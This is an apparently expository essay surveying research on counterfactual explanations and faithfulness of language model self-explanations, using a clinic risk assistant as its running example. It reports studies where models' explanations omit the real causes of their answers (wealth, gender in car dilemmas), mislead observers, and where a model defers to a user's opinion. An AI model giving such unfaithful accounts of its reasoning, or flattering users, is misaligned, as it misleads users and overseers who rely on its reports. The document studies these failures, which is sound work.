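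If the verdict is a single token, the size of the bias in the clinic example is easy to calculate. Deleting the mention of smoking lowers the rate of "high risk" from 80% to 30%. Of 100 original runs, 80 gave "high risk". In the replay, 30 of those stay "high risk" and 50 switch to "low risk", while the 20 original "low risk" answers stay the same. An original "high risk" answer therefore has a 37.5% chance of staying "high risk" in the replay, compared with a 30% chance of "high risk" in a fresh run. Over all 100 runs, both methods give "high risk" 30% of the time, so they differ only in which original answer is paired with which new one.

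Beckers proposes treating the sampling as truly random. The original run then shows only what happened under the original prompt. Since every token depends on the whole prompt, changing the prompt makes every draw a new one. Beckers proves that the counterfactual answers therefore have the same distribution as ordinary answers to the new prompt, so anyone can get them by running the model again. A user who wants a certain kind of counterfactual can add an explicit rule, which Beckers calls a selection function. For explanations, the rule might admit only answers that differ greatly from the original relative to the size of the edit, and that are at least as probable under their own prompt as the original answer is under its prompt.

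This seems right for the doctor, who wants to know whether the smoking matters, because the randomness of one run has no bearing on that. Replaying makes more sense for developers who run their own models, because using the same randomness across runs removes some of the noise from a comparison. Beckers himself mentions later work that uses replaying to compare models with fewer samples.

### Keeping the meaning fixed

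Replaying also goes wrong when the same token means different things in the two situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions, playing a text adventure. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The what-if question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion. A token-level replay makes "2" more likely, so an agent that was cautious with the bear becomes more likely to act recklessly with the lion.

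Their method holds the meaning of the action fixed instead, in three steps:

1. Label the original action with an abstraction, such as "cautious", and infer what luck at the level of that label would fit it.
2. Use that luck to work out how likely each label is in the new situation.
3. Translate the labels back into actions, in proportion to how often the model would ordinarily choose them.

If the agent normally picks the two cautious lion options 30% and 20% of the time, then in the counterfactual where it is cautious, it picks them 60% and 40% of the time. This method needs only samples from the model, though many of them, so it works with black-box access.

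In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered GPT2-XL's internal state to turn biographies of men into biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their own method. Their method is built to favor the original profession, which makes the difference less impressive. The choice of abstraction also determines which effects can show up. If the model associates women with different jobs, the change of profession is a real effect of the edit, and a method that suppresses it would hide the bias an auditor is looking for.

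### Changing a concept instead of a word

To find out whether the assistant treats men and women differently, the clinic has to change "man", "his" and "he" in the description together. Masking one word isn't enough, because each of the three indicates the patient's sex. The clinic is editing a concept, meaning a feature that a person would recognize however the text expresses it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define a concept's causal effect as the average shift in the model's answers when the concept takes other values and everything else stays the same:

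$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\Big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ the concept, $V$ the set of alternative values and $Y$ the answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. If the share of "high risk" answers falls from 80% to 30%, the effect is 0.58, while a fall from 80% to 75% gives 0.007.

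In their experiments, GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question and writes the edited versions, and the model under study answers each version 50 times. Estimating every effect separately from so few answers would be unreliable. Because the divergence can never be negative, chance alone can make a concept with no effect appear to have a small one. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a single Bayesian model to the whole dataset, assuming that concepts in the same category, such as symptoms or demographics, have effects of similar size, though the direction can differ from question to question. Each estimate moves toward what is typical for its category, but less so when the data behind it are strong. As a result, a concept with an unusual effect may look more typical than it is.

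The faithfulness score is the correlation between how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason and that concept's causal effect. The causal effects are estimated with a statistical model that pools data across questions.

| | Questions about social stereotypes | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
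| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. With only 30 questions per column, the intervals overlap too much to show which of these language models from 2023 and 2024 was the most faithful.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing the ambiguity of the situation. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often chose the one who had asked for help. Wealth had the largest effect in the question, at 0.64, but none of the explanations mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model refuse when a question mentions a social group. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed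 at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### How a bad edit spoils the estimate

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the edits, and Matton and colleagues publish several that GPT-4o got wrong. In one, GPT-4o was told to remove a patient's gender. It deleted the word "man" but left "he" and "his" in place. The edited text still showed that the patient was male, so the measured effect of gender would be too small.

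Other edits changed too much. When GPT-4o swapped the races of a Black man and a White woman, it also swapped their genders, so any change in the answers could be due to either swap. In another case, it removed an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass". The answers may then change because the question no longer makes sense, rather than because the ultrasound finding matters.

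Correlated concepts can hide each other's effects even when every edit is clean. One of the exam patients is unemployed and lives in a low-income neighborhood. If an edit removes her employment status, the neighborhood still suggests that she is poor. In the clinic, suppose a patient's record mentions both smoking and nicotine patches. Removing either one might lower the rate of "high risk" answers only from 80% to 78%, because the other still suggests that the patient smokes, while removing both might lower it to 30%. Testing one concept at a time would lead the doctor to conclude that smoking hardly matters. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts together but leave this to future work. A clinic could start with pairs of concepts that a doctor would expect to go together, and have someone read every edited description before it is given to the model.

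### Benchmarks where the right answer is known

Whether to keep everything else the same when editing one concept depends on which effect is being measured. If an applicant had been a woman, her education and work history might also have been different. Keeping them fixed measures the direct effect of gender, and letting them change measures the total effect. Both are legitimate, but a method that estimates one will score badly against a benchmark that measures the other.

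For *CEBaB* (2022), the earliest benchmark for concept effects, human editors rewrote restaurant reviews to change one thing, such as making the food bad instead of good. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports that this expanded 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. It calls the results "approximate counterfactuals" because nobody knows what the original diner would have written if the food had been bad.

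Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by inventing the process that produces the texts. They cover job applications, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. For each, they specify which concepts influence which others, with random noise in every link. GPT-4o turns the resulting values into text, following a template and a made-up persona. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the noise, template and persona, recompute everything downstream and have GPT-4o write the text again. This is the same idea as reusing a model's random draws, applied to writing the prompt. They set the temperature to zero and treat the result as exact, though the output can still vary slightly.

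Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on whether they put concept changes in the right order of importance. The best method, which scored 0.74 out of 1, searches existing texts for one that has the changed concept and is otherwise as similar as possible, as judged by a model trained on the task. Having a language model write the edited text instead scored 0.49, about what guessing would give. On *CEBaB*, editing had done better than matching. Toker and colleagues explain that language models edit much as people do, so a benchmark made of human edits favors them. That is plausible, but LIBERTy favors matching, because the matched texts come from the same invented process as the reference answers, whereas the editing model has to guess how that process works.

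The benchmark also shows how much each model's output changes when a concept changes. In job applications, changing race, gender or age affected GPT-4o's output less than that of three smaller models trained on the data. Toker and colleagues attribute this to training against bias. But in the interviews with nurses, changing race affected GPT-4o's output more than that of any of the other four models.

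## Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Asking the model for a counterfactual takes one generation, whereas searching a 20-word prompt word by word takes hundreds. The doctor can type "What is the smallest change to this description that would have made you answer low risk?" and the assistant will write an edited description, called a self-generated counterfactual, within seconds. Unlike the assistant's paragraph of reasons, this is easy to check. She pastes the edited description into a new conversation, and if the answer changes, the counterfactual is valid.

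### Why the check needs a new conversation

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced this check for language models' explanations of their own answers. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate's résumé for a senior software job. They ask the model for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer, and it changes the candidate's biology degree to one in computer science. In a separate session, the model accepts the edited résumé. The session has to be separate because a chat model's answer depends on the whole conversation, and an earlier request for a résumé that gets a "yes" may be enough to make the model answer "yes".

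This effect can be large. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models by asking them to revise school math problems so that the answer would become a given new number. Mistral Small 24B gave the target number for 86% of its revised problems when the earlier conversation was still in its context, but never did so in a new conversation. Llama 3.1 70B had correctly worked out that a box of treats weighed 16 pounds. When asked for a version with the answer 25, it changed one number, which made the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

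Checking the edit in the original conversation can also make validity look lower than it is. On hypothetical decisions about loans and medical treatment, Llama 3.1 8B's validity was 33% when checked in a new conversation and 9% when checked in the original one. Because the bias can go in either direction, there is no simple way to correct for it. Only the check needs a new conversation, so the model can see its original answer while it writes the edit.

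Madsen and colleagues add that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, since a different prompt or another sample might have produced an edit that works. This is a reasonable caveat when judging the model, but a user who asks only once has just one edit to rely on.

### Large edits work and small ones mostly fail

A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative. If the assistant changes the patient to a healthy 25-year-old athlete, the answer will change, but the doctor will learn almost nothing. She needs an edit that is also close to minimal, but nobody can try every possible edit to free text to find the smallest one that changes the answer.

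Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using cases with only a few features. Their heart disease dataset contains all 1,936 combinations of the allowed values for age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. A second dataset has 1,600 houses, which the model must price above or below $1.5 million. A third has 1,920 combinations of age and education, from which the model must guess whether someone earns over $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every case, so for any case they could look up the nearest one that got the other answer.

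They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's full range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the edited case and $p$ is the number of features. The excess distance of a valid edit is $d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the nearest case to $z$ with the other answer.

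For example, a man has a blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol of 240, and the smallest change that flips the answer is lowering his blood pressure to 130. Blood pressure in the dataset ranges from 110 to 180, so the distance is 20/70 divided by four, or 0.07. If the model's output instead lowers his blood pressure to 110 and his cholesterol to 150, the distance is 0.29 and the excess distance is 0.22. The third measure, exact match, is the share of all cases in which the model gives a smallest possible edit.

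Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They asked each model for an edit that would change its answer and, separately, for the smallest such edit, with the distance formula explained in the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, any edit | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
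| Validity, smallest edit | 36.3% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Excess distance, any edit | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest edit | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact match, any edit | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Exact match, smallest edit | 18.1% | 12.4% | 14.4% |

When the models weren't asked for a small edit, nearly all their edits worked, but most were much larger than necessary. For example, when o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models were asked for a small edit, average validity (the share of edits that worked) fell from 97.14% to 36.30% on the income data. The share of edits that exactly matched the smallest one that would work rose only from 2.89% to 14.9% across all three datasets.

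Small edits are more dangerous for the doctor than edits that overshoot, which would at least change the assistant's answer. A small edit looks precise, but it usually would not change the answer.

### What the failures are not due to

A smallest edit lands just past the point at which the answer changes, where a model's answers vary most, so the edits may have failed only because that point keeps moving. To test this, Mayne and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on 50 versions of the income question at a temperature of 1. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. That is strong evidence against the explanation, though only for one model on the simplest dataset. Rerunning the main experiment at a temperature of 1 also changed the results little. Neither 20 rewordings of the request nor three other distance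 measures removed the trade-off in Llama 3.3 70B.

Poor arithmetic can't explain all of it either. o3 was right every time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, but its smallest edits worked only 32–50% of the time, depending on the dataset. The two DeepSeek models answered the house question correctly at least 98% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, so arithmetic may be part of their problem.

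The researchers suspect that the models don't try to predict their own answers. They read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which discussed what makes houses expensive but never what the model itself would answer. When they told the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits before choosing one, it did, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. This is perhaps unsurprising, since ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

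### Whether larger models do better

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong relationship between performance and model size. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the sentiment of film reviews and on whether one text implies another. Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of edits that change the model's answer. They call this faithfulness, but here it is called validity. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% for the smallest Qwen model to 87% for the largest. Across all settings, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of size.

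The two papers define a minimal edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text survives, because in free text they can't know the smallest edit that would have worked. One of their sample edits changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". In a long review, that edit would count as close to the original because it would leave nearly all the text intact. The measure doesn't penalize it for going far past neutral. Their flip rates are therefore most comparable to the top row of the table above, where nearly every edit worked.

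The range of model sizes matters too. The smallest model in the earlier study had 27 billion parameters, and at that size validity had little room to improve when any edit was allowed. Most of the improvement in Kalyvas and colleagues' results came at smaller sizes. With the plain prompt, Llama's flip rate on film reviews was 3% at 1 billion parameters, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. The gain of 12 points per doubling averages a steep rise among small models and little change among larger ones, so it is not a sound basis for extrapolation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but their results mostly show the opposite. With the plain prompt, the larger model in a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons.

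Flipping a film review also takes no self-knowledge. A model that knows what people consider positive can write a positive review, and will then classify it as positive. Madsen and colleagues had already pointed out that a model could pass the check by imitating humans well at both steps. However, the exact point at which a model stops calling a house expensive is specific to that model. The results are compatible if larger models are better at writing text that clearly belongs to the other category, but no better at finding their own boundary between categories.

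### Edits that look right

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a rationale prompt, which has the model name the words behind its answer and then change only those. This produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. They conclude that the prompt makes explanations look better while lowering faithfulness.

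The results support a narrower version of that claim. Compared with the plain prompt, the flip rate fell in 9 of the 20 combinations and rose in 11, but the falls include all six results for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. For the largest of these, the rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found larger changes in both directions. A similar prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's validity on hypothetical decisions from 90% to 47%, and raised Mistral Small 24B's on math problems from 0% to 72%. A doctor therefore can't judge an edit by whether it changes the symptoms she would have picked.

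Tan and colleagues reversed the order by having models write a counterfactual, check that it flipped the answer, and then name the important words. This method never scored lower than asking for the words directly, and it scored up to 8 percentage points higher. The samples had only 100 reviews, so this is modest evidence of a benefit.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published results yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The most recent test, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), covers 18 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Its nine kinds of questions about a model's own behavior include a request for an edit that would flip the model's answer. A model's skill is its score minus that of a simple rule based only on how the model usually behaves, so zero means no insight into the particular case and 1 is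 the maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, had the best average skill, 0.147.

One example is a school math problem about two people's combined weight, where the correct answer is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note saying that one person's recorded weight was a pound less than the problem implies. All three newer models predicted that the note would not change their answer. But with the note added, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.

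Training on such questions improved the average skill of three open models. But in one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behavior better than the trained Llama did. Much of what the models learn may therefore be useful general knowledge of how language models behave, rather than self-knowledge.

### Checking and shrinking a proposed edit

Anyone who can ask the model for a counterfactual can also run the model on the edited input, so there is little reason to accept the counterfactual untested. Karvonen and colleagues, who train models to predict the effects of edits, make the same point about their own task. Other research finds that models' explanations help observers predict the models' answers, so the edit a model proposes is still a reasonable one to test first.

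Repeated attempts help a model find an edit that changes the label. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model propose an edit, test it on a classifier, and try again with feedback if the label stayed the same. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the edits, 90% of news articles eventually changed category, compared with 42% for a simple one-shot request. It was important to stop at the first success because further rounds sometimes spoiled an edit that worked. The classifier was a separate, smaller model, so the experiment tested the feedback loop and not the language model's knowledge of itself.

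For the clinic, the loop needs a second half that shrinks an edit that flips the answer. An edit flips the answer if it brings the rate of "high risk" below 50%.

1. Ask the assistant for the smallest edit that would change its answer.
2. Run the edited description 100 times, each in a new conversation. If the answer doesn't flip, tell the assistant so and ask for a larger edit, up to five times.
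3. Once an edit works, undo its changes one at a time, and leave out any that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. Weaken what remains, step by step, until the answer no longer flips. Keep the last version that worked and confirm it with 100 new runs.

Suppose the assistant proposes a 58-year-old man who has never smoked, has normal cholesterol and feels no tightness in his chest.

| Description | "High risk" in 100 runs |
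|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Never smoked, normal cholesterol, no tightness (the proposal) | 4 |
| Smokes, normal cholesterol, no tightness | 66 |
| Never smoked, high cholesterol, no tightness | 5 |
| Never smoked, high cholesterol, tightness | 28 |
| Quit ten years ago, high cholesterol, tightness | 36 |
| Quit five years ago, high cholesterol, tightness | 58 |

The model's proposed counterfactual is valid but changes much more than it needs to. It suggests that cholesterol mattered, yet restoring the high cholesterol raised the count only from 4 to 5. The smallest edit that worked was "quit ten years ago". If the true rate with that edit were 50%, a count of 36 or lower would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

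The seven descriptions and the final confirmation take 800 requests, more than a rough word-by-word screen of the same prompt. They give the doctor a readable edit and a fairly precise idea of how much the smoking has to change. She can't be sure this is the smallest possible edit, because making the patient a few years younger might also have flipped the answer, and neither she nor the assistant tried it.

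## Testing whether an explanation predicts behavior

The doctor can check a proposed edit by running it, but the assistant's paragraph of reasons usually doesn't include an edit to run. It does imply how the assistant would answer for similar patients. She can predict the assistant's answers for a few dozen of them, run those cases and count how often she was right. If she predicts better after reading the paragraph than before, she learned something about the assistant from it. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well someone can predict a model's answers to related inputs after reading its explanation.

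### Accurate explanations that mislead

The idea is older than today's language models, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it this way to free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite, so a factually correct explanation led to a wrong prediction.

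For each explanation, a language model wrote up to ten related questions, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each. The researchers excluded questions for which it implied no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions where the implied answer matched the one actually given by the model being explained. On yes/no trivia questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80%. When the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test detects bad explanations.

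Human ratings of the explanations' plausibility were almost uncorrelated with precision (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between different annotators' ratings). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make them more informative about the model.

The 80% is hard to interpret by itself. Random guessing on a yes/no question is right half the time, and someone who knows the model's original answer can often do better than that without any explanation.

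### How much an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have the observer predict twice. The first time, the observer sees the original case, the model's answer and the related case. The second time, the observer also sees the explanation. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the two accuracies, the normalized simulatability gain is

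$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the doctor predicts the assistant's answers for 100 related patients and gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 right with them. Her accuracy rises by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning she made 30% fewer errors with the explanations. A score of 1 means she predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, 0 means they made no difference to her accuracy, and a negative score means they made her predictions worse.

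The researchers used seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, employees who might quit and dilemmas for self-driving cars. The related case was another row of the same dataset that differed in at most two features, except in the dilemmas, which a program generated. Five language models served as observers. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all 18 models tested, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For Claude Opus 4.5, the observers' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 28% of the possible improvement.

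A model with 4 billion parameters came first, which suggests that size matters little beyond a modest level. More reasoning effort barely helped either. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user was more useful to observers than the raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. The doctor may therefore miss little by reading only the explanation.

This is consistent with models' failure to name the smallest edit that would change their answer, because a model may be able to describe roughly which factors affect its answer but be unable to identify the exact point where the answer changes.

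Some of the gain may have little to do with the content of the explanations. Without explanations, the observers overestimated how often the answer would change. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a new answer in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably count this as a benefit of the explanations, but a general warning to expect fewer changes might have corrected many of the same errors without revealing anything about the model's reasons.

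Stronger observers also gained less. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker observers and by about 5 points for the two stronger ones. The difference remains after normalizing with the formula above, which gives a gain of about a third for the weaker observers and under a quarter for the stronger ones.

### When every observer is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it, which happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it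 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar reasons and also reversed its choice. Both models spared the women each time, and neither explanation mentioned gender.

The income dataset has another such case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married manager, citing her occupation, and reversed its prediction when her description changed to Black and divorced. But across that dataset, changes in education made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not, so such cases may not show that models conceal social bias in particular. However, the dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%.

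The rate of highly misleading explanations probably overstates how often an explanation causes the observers' errors, because it includes cases where they would have been wrong anyway. Each model also answered each case only once, so some reversals may be due to chance. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers ran two models repeatedly. An observer who always predicted the most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

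Explanations also earn no credit on this measure for honestly reporting uncertainty. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen arbitrarily because both options killed five people. This explanation may well be accurate, but it doesn't help an observer guess the next answer. In a fairer test, observers would predict how often the model gives a particular answer, and researchers would compare that prediction with the rate over many runs.

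### Unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

Descriptions built from a table are short and tidy, while real prompts often are not. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to find and explain odd behavior in real conversations. It has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, with 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of the responses.
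3. Have an agent propose causes, edit the prompt to test each one, and measure how the behavior rate changes.
4. Have a judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 (3%). With "upper" and "lower" it appeared in 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers do lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%. Gemma was apparently relying on the names more than on the arithmetic.

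The pipeline turns such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The pipeline leaves out claims in between, so chance is unlikely to decide a label. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the agent had thought each proposed cause worth testing.

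Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders break them down into labeled features. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It rated a true claim above a false one 81% of the time, whether it had no tool or any one of the three. The tools didn't improve the estimates of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and two of them made Gemini's worse.

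The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models trained to hide a secret. Such a secret tends to stand out as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In this test, the observer can already see the cause but not how it connects to the behavior. The natural-language autoencoder stated that connection for only 3 of 479 true claims. This is good evidence against reading activations as a way to explain ordinary behavior, at least with current tools. It doesn't apply to methods that alter activations, which the researchers excluded because altering activations comes close to running the experiment.

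### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

A clinic could ask a second model to explain the first one's answer. That would be a poor substitute for the first model's own explanation if models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own workings that an outsider can't get.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by showing the observers another model's explanation in place of the model's own. The other model came from a different family but had given the same answer to the same case.

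| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she was new to the company, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. For a similar employee with a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly guessed each model's second prediction when they read that model's own explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's.

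The advantage is consistent but small, since another model's explanation provides about nine-tenths of the gain. It is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than Mayne and colleagues suggest, because the substitute model was explaining its own answer and had never seen how the other model handles different cases. If GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in the job as a warning sign, that tendency will shape both its answers and its explanations, so the two can match without the model observing its own workings.

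Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both models the same evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 24,000 claims about its own behavior, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and had both predict how new edits would affect Qwen. Then they reversed the roles. Both times, the other model predicted the effects as well as the model itself.

Because both models learned from the same claims, an advantage for the model itself would have been strong evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The lack of an advantage is less conclusive, because the study covered two small models and the researchers suggest that an advantage might still appear with more training data. Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models on questions containing a planted hint, and nobody has explained the difference.

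The results of the swap and the training experiment are consistent, because an explanation can contain information specific to the model that wrote it even if an outsider could learn the same thing by watching that model long enough.

### People as observers

These experiments used language models as observers, whereas the clinic's observer is a doctor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to 700 follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions, for a normalized gain of about 5%. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

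Hong and Roth's results give little support to their conclusion that explanations help people predict the model. They report no significance test for the accuracy, and a rise of two points is small for 28 people and 50 original questions. Participants also always saw the explanations second, so some of the change may come from looking at the question again. The rise in confidence is more worrying for the clinic, because a doctor who feels surer without predicting better is less likely to check the model's answer.

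The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a rule that also covers the follow-up question. Some volunteers found such a rule and applied it, but a persuasive detail misled others. One volunteer noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models acting as observers gained much more from the explanations, 30 to 32 points on average for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. These models could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Their yes/no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had passed a qualifying test and followed strict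 rules about what an explanation implies. A gain measured with language models is therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary reader will learn.

### Training models to explain themselves better

If observers can score an explanation, developers can train a model to earn better scores. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and have the model answer with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly. Training then makes the first model more likely to write the successful version and less likely to write the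 failed one.

In one test, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically find it unacceptable but that it would adjust its answer to match her opinion. The training makes the model's deference to users visible but doesn't stop it. In the clinic, such a model might disclose that it had answered "low risk" because the referring doctor's note called the patient healthy.

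On logic questions with planted cues, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could detect from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On ordinary related questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training also did little for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues and from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and ordinary questions, so a model whose explanations mention a hint it followed may be no better at explaining the rest of its behavior.

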